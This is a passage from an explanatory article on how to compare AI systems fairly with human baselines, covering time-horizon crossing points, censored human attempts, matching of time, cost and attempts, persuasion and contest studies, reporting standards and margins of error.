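*t*\* = 2<sup>(*a*<sub>M</sub> − *a*<sub>H</sub>)/(*b*<sub>M</sub> − *b*<sub>H</sub>)</sup>

For the baseliners, *a* is 2.55 and *b* is 0.39; for OpenAI's GPT-5, they are 4.1 and 0.58. The two curves therefore cross at 2^(1.55/0.19), or about 286 minutes (269 without rounding). GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

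The formula becomes unstable when the slopes are similar, because it divides by the difference between them. Suppose the model's intercept is 0.75 higher than the human one:

| Difference between the slopes | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 minutes |
| 0.1 | 3 hours |
| 0.05 | 23 days |
| 0.025 | about 2,000 years |

Each time the difference between the slopes halves, the number of minutes at which the curves cross is squared. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross and the model is ahead at every length.

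Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the baseliners'. Its human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, although METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. The re-analysis warned against taking the figure seriously, but the result suggests that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as METR's baseliners across the range of tasks the baseliners had tried.

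The re-analysis then estimated how the results would change if the baseliners had been better motivated. METR's curve gives them a 22 percent chance of success on a 16-hour task. Raising this to 50 percent without changing the intercept reduces the human slope to about 0.26 and the horizon of Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes. It also reverses the order of two models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a shorter horizon than Opus 4.5 with the original baseline, at 440 minutes, but a slightly longer one with the stronger baseline, at 39.4 minutes.

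The success rates change much less than the horizons. On an eight-hour task, the fitted curves give the baseliners about a 28 percent chance of success, Opus 4.5 about 43 percent and the hypothetical stronger baseliners about 56 percent. These figures are far more useful than a crossing point thousands of years away. They also show that whether Opus 4.5 beat people on long tasks depends on how often properly motivated people would succeed, which METR did not measure.

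Another weakness of the crossing point is that the slopes are hard to estimate. In its March note, METR found that its curves predicted success on unseen tasks better when all the models shared one slope than when each had its own. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on nearly all of their measures. A few failures on very easy tasks can also make a model's curve too shallow. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

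Much stronger models have come out since, and they very probably beat METR's baseliners on tasks of every length METR tested. The data still can't show how these models compare with engineers who have good reasons to keep working on a hard task.

### What a failed attempt shows

An attempt that ends without success still contains information. It is a censored attempt, which shows that the task would have taken that person longer than the time they spent. Suppose six people try a task with an eight-hour limit. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 6 hours, and three are still working when the time runs out. The geometric mean of the successful times is

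(2 × 3 × 6)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 3.3 hours

This is a poor measure of how long the task takes, since half of the people needed more than eight hours.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the share of people who would still be unfinished at each time:

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>) over all success times up to *t*

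Here *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of people still working just before a success time, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the number who succeed at that time. In the example:

| Time | Still working | Succeed | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | 1 | 5/6, or 83% |
| 3 hours | 5 | 1 | 4/6, or 67% |
| 6 hours | 4 | 1 | 3/6, or 50% |

The median is 6 hours, the first time at which the unfinished share falls to half. Researchers could instead assume that the times follow a log-normal distribution, as METR's roughly do, and fit it to all six attempts, which gives a median of about 7.4 hours. A model that solved half of all tasks like this one would have a time horizon of 3.3 hours if researchers used only the successes, and about twice that if they used every attempt.

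The HCAST contributor gives a more extreme example, in which one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. With an eight-hour limit, successful attempts at both tasks take between 1 and 8 hours, so the tasks appear equally long. The difference is visible only when failures are counted, because about 78 percent of people finish the first task in time and about 7 percent finish the second.

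The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that people who stop at a given moment had the same prospects as those who continue. This is reasonable when an eight-hour limit stops everyone, because the limit does not depend on how well anyone is doing. But people are more likely to quit when they are stuck, so the assumption is not reasonable for those who choose to stop.

If the three unsuccessful people in the example had given up after one hour, only three people would still have been working at the first success. The unfinished share would fall to two-thirds at 2 hours and one-third at 3 hours, so the median would be 3 hours instead of 6. The estimate would halve even though the task and the three people who solved it were the same, because the method treats the people who gave up as if they would have done as well as those who kept going.

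Without that assumption, the data are consistent with a wide range of medians. The median is still 6 hours if none of the quitters would have finished within that time, but just over 1 hour if all three were about to succeed when they quit. METR's bonuses encouraged this kind of quitting, so a survival analysis of its data would probably be better than leaving the failures out, but it would not fully solve the problem.

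Researchers can do more to prevent quitting than to correct for it afterwards. For a best-effort baseline, they can pay people for the whole session and add a bonus for the quality of the result, so that nobody earns more by leaving early. METR partly did this in its instructions for RE-Bench. Baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the highest score they could, with no target at which to stop, so even a disappointing attempt produced a usable score.

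If people quit, researchers should ask them why right away. Someone who leaves because of a power cut can reasonably count as censored at that point, while someone who is stuck should probably count as unfinished for the full time allowed. Researchers could also offer a few randomly chosen quitters more money to return. If most of them then finish quickly, the original failures mainly reflected low motivation.

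### Well-paid reviewers

A clear win for AI is harder to dismiss when the people it beat were rewarded for good work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) took its human baseline from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics reviews of their draft papers before they submit them to a journal. Experts in each field choose the reviewers. The service pays the reviewers well and tells them that a good review will probably lead to more paid work or a chance to submit a paper of their own. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

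King and Worthington compared 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. In one condition the model had the reviewers' own guidelines and no tools, and in another it had a custom prompt and web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human ones.

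An AI judge may be biased toward text written by AI, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The editors preferred the AI reviews, which is further evidence that such a bias alone doesn't explain the result.

The pay and the prospect of more work make it hard to argue that the AI won only because the reviewers didn't care. Still, the design can't establish that the reviewers were "at their best". The guidelines asked for at least one and a half to two pages, and a conscientious reviewer might reasonably stop soon after that, while the model ran at its maximum reasoning setting. Paying some of the reviewers to spend another day on the same paper would show how much better their reviews could have been.

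## Matching the machine's time, cost and number of attempts

An AI model may take a minute to produce an answer that takes a person an hour, or a thousand copies of it may each produce an answer in that hour. "The same conditions" can therefore mean equal clock time, equal cost, equal attempts or an equal result, and the choice can determine whether the person or the model does better.

Suppose an engineer takes four hours to try to fix a bug, costs $400 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. A model takes 10 minutes and $5 per attempt and succeeds 30 percent of the time. (These figures are invented.) If the model's attempts are independent and a reliable test shows when the bug is gone, the comparison looks like this:

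| What is equal | Engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (one each) | 60% | 30% |
| Clock time (4 hours) | 60% | over 99%, with 24 attempts in a row |
| Cost ($400) | 60% | over 99%, with 80 attempts |
| Result (at least 60%) | 4 hours, $400 | 30 minutes, $15, with 3 attempts |

The engineer wins only when each side gets one attempt. The model wins the other comparisons, but those wins depend on the reliable test to show which fix works. Without it, the model would have to pick a fix at random, and its chance of success would stay at 30 percent however many fixes it produced. Repeated attempts may also keep failing on the same problems, as the teams' attempts did in the FrontierMath competition.

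Giving the human and the machine the same number of attempts is the right comparison when a mistake can't be undone. Equal clock time suits work with a deadline, but it doesn't limit how many copies of the model can run at once, so 24 copies could make all 24 attempts in ten minutes. A buyer will usually care most about how the two compare at equal cost, or about what each costs to reach the same result.

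### Persuasion at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how much of an AI's advantage comes from speed. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

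The researchers went to some trouble to find strong human persuaders and prepare them:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
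| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 paid hours, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves. Their pay for each conversation rose as they came closer to the AI's persuasiveness, and the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

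The AI's lead over every group was too large to be explained by chance. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had an individual estimate above the AI's, which is fairly good evidence that even the best people in these groups could not beat it.

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed somebody's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). In an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

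The second experiment also included a slowed-down AI. Normally the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers delayed the slowed AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write messages of human length. Models are poor at keeping to a word count, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

ℓ<sub>t</sub> = (*E* − *p*<sub>t</sub>*M*<sub>t</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

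Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the data they had collected by day *t*, *M*<sub>t</sub> is the model's average length so far, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the new target. If they want an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, the target for the second half is (51 − 28.5)/0.5, or 45 words. The slowed AI's final average was 55 words.

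At that speed and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI therefore beat the debaters when each side worked at its own pace, but tied with them when it had to write at human speed and length. The first comparison is more relevant to a campaign manager, who has no reason to slow the AI down. The second is better evidence of who argues more persuasively per message, and on that measure the best-prepared people were about as good as the AI.

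The slowed AI still wrote more than the coached debaters, roughly 350 words per conversation compared with about 280, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs averaged 4.7. The researchers also changed length and delay together, so it's impossible to say which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. But the coached debaters were about as persuasive as the slowed AI with only about five claims per conversation, so the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation.

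The chat software slowed people down because nobody could paste text and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but a campaigner with a file of prepared answers could normally send more facts, sooner. The AI's lead over people with ordinary tools might therefore be smaller than measured.

None of these experiments equalised cost between humans and AI. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £33, and the canvasser can hold only one at a time. An AI is almost certainly far cheaper and can talk to thousands of people at once, so at equal cost its advantage would be much larger than a few points per conversation.

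In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI worked at full speed, so it isn't clear whether it would also have increased donations more than the canvassers did at a human pace.

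The effects faded considerably. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. A few months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the people had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Equal computing time in TasteVal

*TasteVal* gave experts and models equal computing budgets and compared how much each side needed to reach an equal result. Jaffe and Sherburn call the ratio the compute multiplier:

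multiplier = *C*<sub>expert</sub>(*s*) / *C*<sub>model</sub>(*s*)

The score *s* is the worse of the two sides' final scores, and *C*(*s*) is the computing time a side needed to reach it. For the side that did worse, *C*(*s*) is always its full 40-hour budget.

In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. The model passes that score after 20 hours and goes on to reach 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2, and the model's later progress doesn't affect it. If the expert had instead passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would have been 10/40, or 0.25.

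Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means that it needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match the experts' 40-hour results. The confidence interval runs from about 9 to 35 hours. The multiplier measures speed, and Opus 5.5's final results were only moderately better than the experts'. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, it averaged 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31.

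The number of attempts favoured the experts, because only their best attempt on each task counted, whereas the model's figure is an average over six runs. If the researchers had also used the model's best run, its lead would probably have grown.

The difference in cost favoured the experts even more. An average human run cost about thirty times as much as one with Opus 5.5, mostly because of salary. The experts worked a median of 67 hours at $119 an hour, or about $8,000.

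Spending the difference on the model might help less than expected. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the earlier Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its cost rose by 53 percent and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient. The interval for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement.

On RE-Bench and PaperBench, people overtook the AI agents once both had enough hours, and the same could in principle happen here. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that a longer computing budget would have put the experts ahead. They also rescored all the runs as if they had ended earlier, and from 10 hours onwards Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. It would probably have fallen if the experts had been catching up. But human results varied a great deal, and people who had planned for 40 hours might have worked differently with 10, so this is weak evidence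 about what would happen with 100.

The results also showed no budget at which experts became better value. On the four tasks where the researchers plotted score against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better for less money. In METR's speedrun comparison, which used models from a few months earlier, people were still better value at high budgets.

One condition was the same for people and the model but harder on people. An automatic monitor checked every proposed experiment and rejected those that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human run and 0.5 per run with Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69 percent between their first and last 10 hours of computing, so they were still learning the format. Rejected proposals used none of the computing budget, but people had to spend time rewriting them, and some practice beforehand would have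 helped.

### Contest rules

Each country sends up to six school pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard under much looser conditions. People first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the system spent up to three days on some of them.

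A year later the conditions were much closer. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and the official wording of the problems. Google DeepMind's model also worked within the contest time, and nobody translated the problems for it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that both systems solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal threshold.

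That same month, the mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, objected to treating an AI's capability as a single quantity. He argued that it varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the AI's resources, the help it gets and how its developers report the results. People's medals would also change if the contest conditions did. A pupil who gets no medal under the normal rules might well win one if given three days per problem, as DeepMind's system was in 2024.

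The number of attempts is harder to check than the time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that AI systems often write several solutions, grade them and submit the best, a method called best-of-*n*. The article compares this to several students working separately and then choosing one solution to hand in. If each of a country's six contestants had an independent 30 percent chance of solving a problem, and they could recognise a correct proof, the team would have an 88 percent chance of solving it.

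Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. But he said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, argues that an arbiter outside the companies should set and publish the conditions. It also disputes claims that the AI solutions were "officially graded", because having a few individual graders check them is not the same as going through the contest's own process.

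In the discussion under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one commenter called Tao's argument denial. Another answered that he was willing to compare AI with people but wanted the comparison to meet a professional research standard, with the method stated in advance. A better objection to Tao is that the companies had already matched the most visible conditions, which is why Willison thought Google's 2025 result much more impressive than its 2024 one.

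Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. The systems produced correct proofs of five problems within the contest time, and that is true however many copies worked on them. Tao's objection weakens only the claim that one attempt by such a system was as good as one attempt by a gold medallist, which depends on how many attempts the system made.

The score was also a poor measure of the systems' ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Systems of quite different ability could therefore all have scored 35. Five pupils solved all six problems that year.

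In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 100 percent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, as NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports. A perfect score shows that AI can solve a whole IMO paper, but it can't show whether the models are better than those seven contestants, because neither group could have scored higher. Telling them apart would require harder problems or a comparison of how much time or money each needed.

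In team contests, an AI system and a human team can have the same time limit but very different amounts of labour available. At the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading university competition, three students share one computer for five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems that year and the best team solved 11. Copies of a model can work on all 12 problems from the first minute, whereas the three students have to take turns typing. The result shows who solved more problems in the time allowed, but it is a poor guide to how a model compares with a student working on a single problem.

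Contest rules can also favour people. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task, see each one's score on every part, and keep their best result on each part. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had one submission per run and no feedback. It beat the average contestant on one task and did worse on two. It would very likely have scored higher with 49 more submissions and the same feedback, so the two losses are weak evidence that contestants were better at the problems.

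### How time limits change AI scores

Human scores usually rise with time, and so do AI scores, at different rates for different models. *OWE-Bench* ran six models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The time limits ranged from the full time, typically eight hours, down to 1/128 of it, or under four minutes for an eight-hour task.

All six models scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 percentage points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full time. The two were level at one-quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. If engineers had scored between the two models at the full limit, whether AI beat them would have depended on which model was tested. With a one-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have been the stronger model.

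The models also use different shares of their time limits. GPT-6 Astra works until its time is nearly up, whereas Fable 5.2 stops after 82 to 88 percent of the limit and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60 to 75 percent. A limit can therefore affect a model that never reaches it. When the researchers told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, even though about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Allowing 16 hours added another 10.8 points on aircraft design. GLM-5.3 did no better on aircraft design with 16 hours than with eight.

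Gonthier's students did worse under a time limit even though it gave them more time than they needed, and so did Opus 5.5. Even when people and models get the same generous limit, it can still affect their performance, so researchers also have to match how the limit is worded.

More attempts could not make up for less time in each. On five tasks, the researchers ran Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either once with the full time limit or twice with half of it, and submitted whichever short run did better on practice cases. The single long run won by 5.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). Choosing the short run with the higher final score would have narrowed the gap only to 3.4 points. The same total hours can thus give quite different scores, so a baseline in which one person works for eight hours should be compared with one eight-hour model run, not eight one-hour runs.

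Choosing among attempts is also harder than pass@*k* scoring implies. When a model had eight attempts at a task, picking the one that did best on practice cases improved results about half as much as picking the actual best one.

*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in ranking within an hour. It tested 15 models on 85 tasks that involve repairing or completing scientific software. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9 percent. Fable 5.1 overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1 percent, against Astra's 63.1.

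Geng and colleagues worked out the earlier scores from the records of one-hour runs, so a model told it had ten minutes might have worked faster. *OWE-Bench* also reran the models with shorter limits and still found Astra ahead when time was short, which makes the early part of the result more believable. The final order is less certain, because Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each task. Fable 5.1 also cost about $7.90 per task and Astra $3.56, so the ranking at one hour is not a ranking by value for money.

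Agents may also leave much of their budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents could check their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One spent just over a third of the money and the other about 40 percent, and both finished hours before the deadline. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers rejected both results.

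The agents evidently stopped before they judged the work good enough, since their own automated reviews had never recommended acceptance. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second check with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced similar failures. The result is weak evidence of what AI can do in research now, because it comes from only two papers and more capable models have come out since.

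People and agents given equal budgets may use them very unequally. Kirgis and colleagues gave their two agents an extra day after the first drafts, but neither agent's paper improved enough to be accepted. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never went back to them. Researchers can offer more money to bring back people who give up. The equivalent for an agent is to change its instructions or restart it with the remaining budget.

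## Reporting a baseline and checking a published claim

Readers can allow for a short time limit or an unusual group of participants only if they know about it, and often they don't. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test AI models on questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. Only one mentioned a time limit for the participants, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Kang and colleagues point out that some of the studies may have been very careful, but readers can't tell which.

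### What to put in the report

Under STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, evaluators must at least report how much time participants in a human baseline had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or design software. For full credit, evaluators must also explain how they motivated participants to do well and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. They should also report any problems, such as signs that participants weren't trying.

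The time people spend can be as informative as the time they are allowed. If experts have eight hours and nearly all use the full time, the limit probably lowered their scores. If they leave after two hours, they more likely finished or lost interest.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented one-paragraph example. In it, experts have eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three people outside the sample. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and they average 7.5 minutes per question, with a range from 2 to 25.

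These requirements exist because an unfairly low baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a safety report, that error leads to too much caution, and in a product announcement it exaggerates what the product can do.

STREAM also requires these details in the developer's own report, even when someone else ran the human tests. An appendix to *VISTA* gives them for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The 486 players attended 90-minute sessions, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. Without that appendix, a reader would not know that the organisers stopped slow players.

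A good description helps readers find problems that the researchers may not have considered. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports that 162 people signed up for its main study, 112 finished and 104 stayed in the analysis. Those 104 people solved 90.5 percent of the puzzles, with two minutes and up to four tries for each. From this, readers can see that a model with one try would be at a disadvantage, and they can estimate the effect of the 58 missing people. If those 58 had solved only 70 percent, the average for all 162 would have been about 83 percent.

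STREAM covers reporting but not the quality of the test, so a poor baseline could get full marks. For test design, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to plan around the differences between people and machines, give both the same trials, and follow good practice in psychology, which includes running a pilot, randomising trial order and reporting how much people vary.

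They demonstrated this with 134 people recruited online, who learned to recognise objects from either five examples or one. The objects were meaningless computer-generated shapes, so experience of real objects would not help. Blurred reminders stayed on the screen to reduce the demands on memory. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy objects, five examples | 94.6 | 92.7 |
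| Easy objects, one example | 95.8 | 54.4 |
| Hard objects, five examples | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| Hard objects, one example | 70.4 | 36.7 |

The algorithm beat people on hard objects with five examples but did far worse than them with one example. A single overall score would have hidden this, so human and machine results are worth reporting separately for each kind of item.

Company reports have not always included a human baseline. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

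On one of those tests, in virology, the experts had to pick every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one, which favours Gemini. This difference in format could change a score by many points. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 percent in the easier format and 44 percent in the harder one, though on slightly different sets of questions.

### The human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE

SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, show what can happen when nobody examines the human score closely. The systems tested in *SuperGLUE* (2019) scored nearly 20 points below people. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard.

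Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where the human scores came from. These are some of them:

| Test | People | Hourly pay | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Workers advised to answer five questions in two minutes | $9 | One person's answers, checked against other people's |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Workers asked to spend a minute per question | $10.50 | Majority vote |
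| MultiRC (SuperGLUE) | Four native speakers | Unknown | Majority vote |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | Workers who passed a short test | $17 | Majority vote of five |
| Six other SuperGLUE tasks | Workers at or above the median in training | $23.75 | Majority vote of five |

On another SuperGLUE task, ReCoRD, 2,257 workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the human scores. This is plausible but hard to prove because the tasks differed in many other ways.

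SQuAD 1.1's method probably lowered the human score too, because if two people chose slightly different but equally good answers, one of them could lose credit. Majority votes raise the human score. If five people each have an independent 80 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but a majority-vote score still measures a small group rather than a typical person.

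On most SuperGLUE tasks, people also answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100, or 3 percent of the test. People scored 89 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 points from the choice of questions alone. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4 percent, so its lead was within that margin.

Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. As with ImageNet's labels, such errors can make careful people lose points that a trained system gets.

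Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but said they couldn't show that people were better either. Both conclusions seem right, since the errors pointed in both directions. Models have since improved so much that both benchmarks are too easy to separate the best ones, and researchers have moved on to harder tests.

### Two baselines from 2026

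In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) built a human baseline at almost no cost from solve times recorded by Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical programming problems. For each of 50 problems, they took the geometric mean of the five fastest times. Measured against this baseline, the strongest models as of April 2026 had 50% time horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours.

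The five fastest people can be different for every problem, so there may be nobody who could match the baseline consistently. This makes the problems look shorter than they would be for most strong solvers, and it shortens the models' horizons too. But the clock starts when the website publishes a problem, so someone who first looks at it an hour later gets an extra hour added to their time, which makes the problem look longer. People who tried and failed don't appear in the data, so there are no censored attempts to analyse.

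Holmes and Schmitt explain how the timing works and warn that their baseline is probably too short. Because of that description, the result is still useful as a measure of how models do on problems that take the quickest people a few hours, as opposed to problems that take an ordinary mathematician a few hours.

*AppSci-Bench* has a much smaller baseline, with two people per task, each working with an AI coding assistant under a soft four-hour limit. Each task is to build a software agent for a business. Averaged over the seven tasks, people scored 58 percent and the AI agent scored 54. Almost all of the difference comes from one task, checking suppliers' invoices, on which both people scored 99 and the agent averaged 72. On the other six tasks, people and the agent both averaged 51.

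The agent's figures are averages over three successful builds. Leaving out failed builds favours the agent, because they score zero in the benchmark's main results. Comparing the agent with the stronger of the two people favours the people, because the better of two attempts will often beat an average even when the people and the agent are equally good.

The section on the baseline gives the four-hour limit but not the time people took, so readers can't tell whether four hours was enough. A bigger problem is how much the participants' scores differed. Two people doing the same task scored 17 points apart on average, about four times the overall difference between people and the agent, so testing two other people could easily have reversed the result.

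### Why the margin of error must include people

Many published margins of error allow for the choice of questions but not for the choice of people. Answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who is careless, or very good, affects every answer they give. If *n* people each attempt the same *m* items, the variance of their average score is roughly

σ<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n* + σ<sub>I</sub><sup>2</sup>/*m* + σ<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*nm*)

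Here σ<sub>P</sub> is how much people differ in ability, σ<sub>I</sub> is how much items differ in difficulty, and σ<sub>E</sub> covers everything else, including luck. Suppose people average 70 percent and these three values are 10, 20 and 40 points. The 95 percent margins of error are then:

| People | Items each | Margin | Margin if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 9.5 points | 2.8 points |
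| 5 | 2,000 | 8.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 200 | 4.0 points | 0.9 points |

Increasing the number of people tenfold cuts the margin of error by more than half, but doing the same with items barely reduces it. In practice, the margins for five people are even wider, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ.

Researchers who have the individual answers can estimate the margin by resampling. They randomly draw a new set of people from the original participants, allowing repeats, do the same with the items, and recalculate the difference between the human and AI scores. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the differences as the interval. If the claim concerns only those exact items, they can keep the items fixed but still need to resample the people.

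Even careful studies can report intervals that are too narrow. Cowley and colleagues give an interval of 94.3 to 94.8 percent for people's accuracy on easy objects with five examples. That is about the width they would get if more than 20,000 answers had each come from a different person. If the 134 participants' own averages had a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be about 0.8 points either way, roughly three times as wide. Their main conclusion still holds, because the algorithm was 41 points behind people on easy objects with one example.

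The intervals in *TasteVal* understate the uncertainty because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the model's runs but kept the human results fixed. Opus 5.5's interval for efficiency relative to the experts, 1.15 to 4.37, therefore doesn't account for the chance that other experts would have done better. If a second group of experts had needed 13 percent less computing time to reach the same scores, the lower end would have fallen to 1, which means no advantage. Opus 5.5 is still more likely than not to be ahead. Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge the same limitation in their own intervals.

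### An ordered check

The following questions apply to any claim that an AI system is better than humans. Three that can settle the matter without arithmetic come first.

1. What exactly is the claim, and which people is it about?
2. Who took the test, how many were there, and how many dropped out?
3. Did people and the AI do the same tasks, in the same format, with the same scoring?
4. How long did people have, and how long did they take?
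5. What could they see and use, including AI?
6. Did they have enough practice and a reason to try hard?
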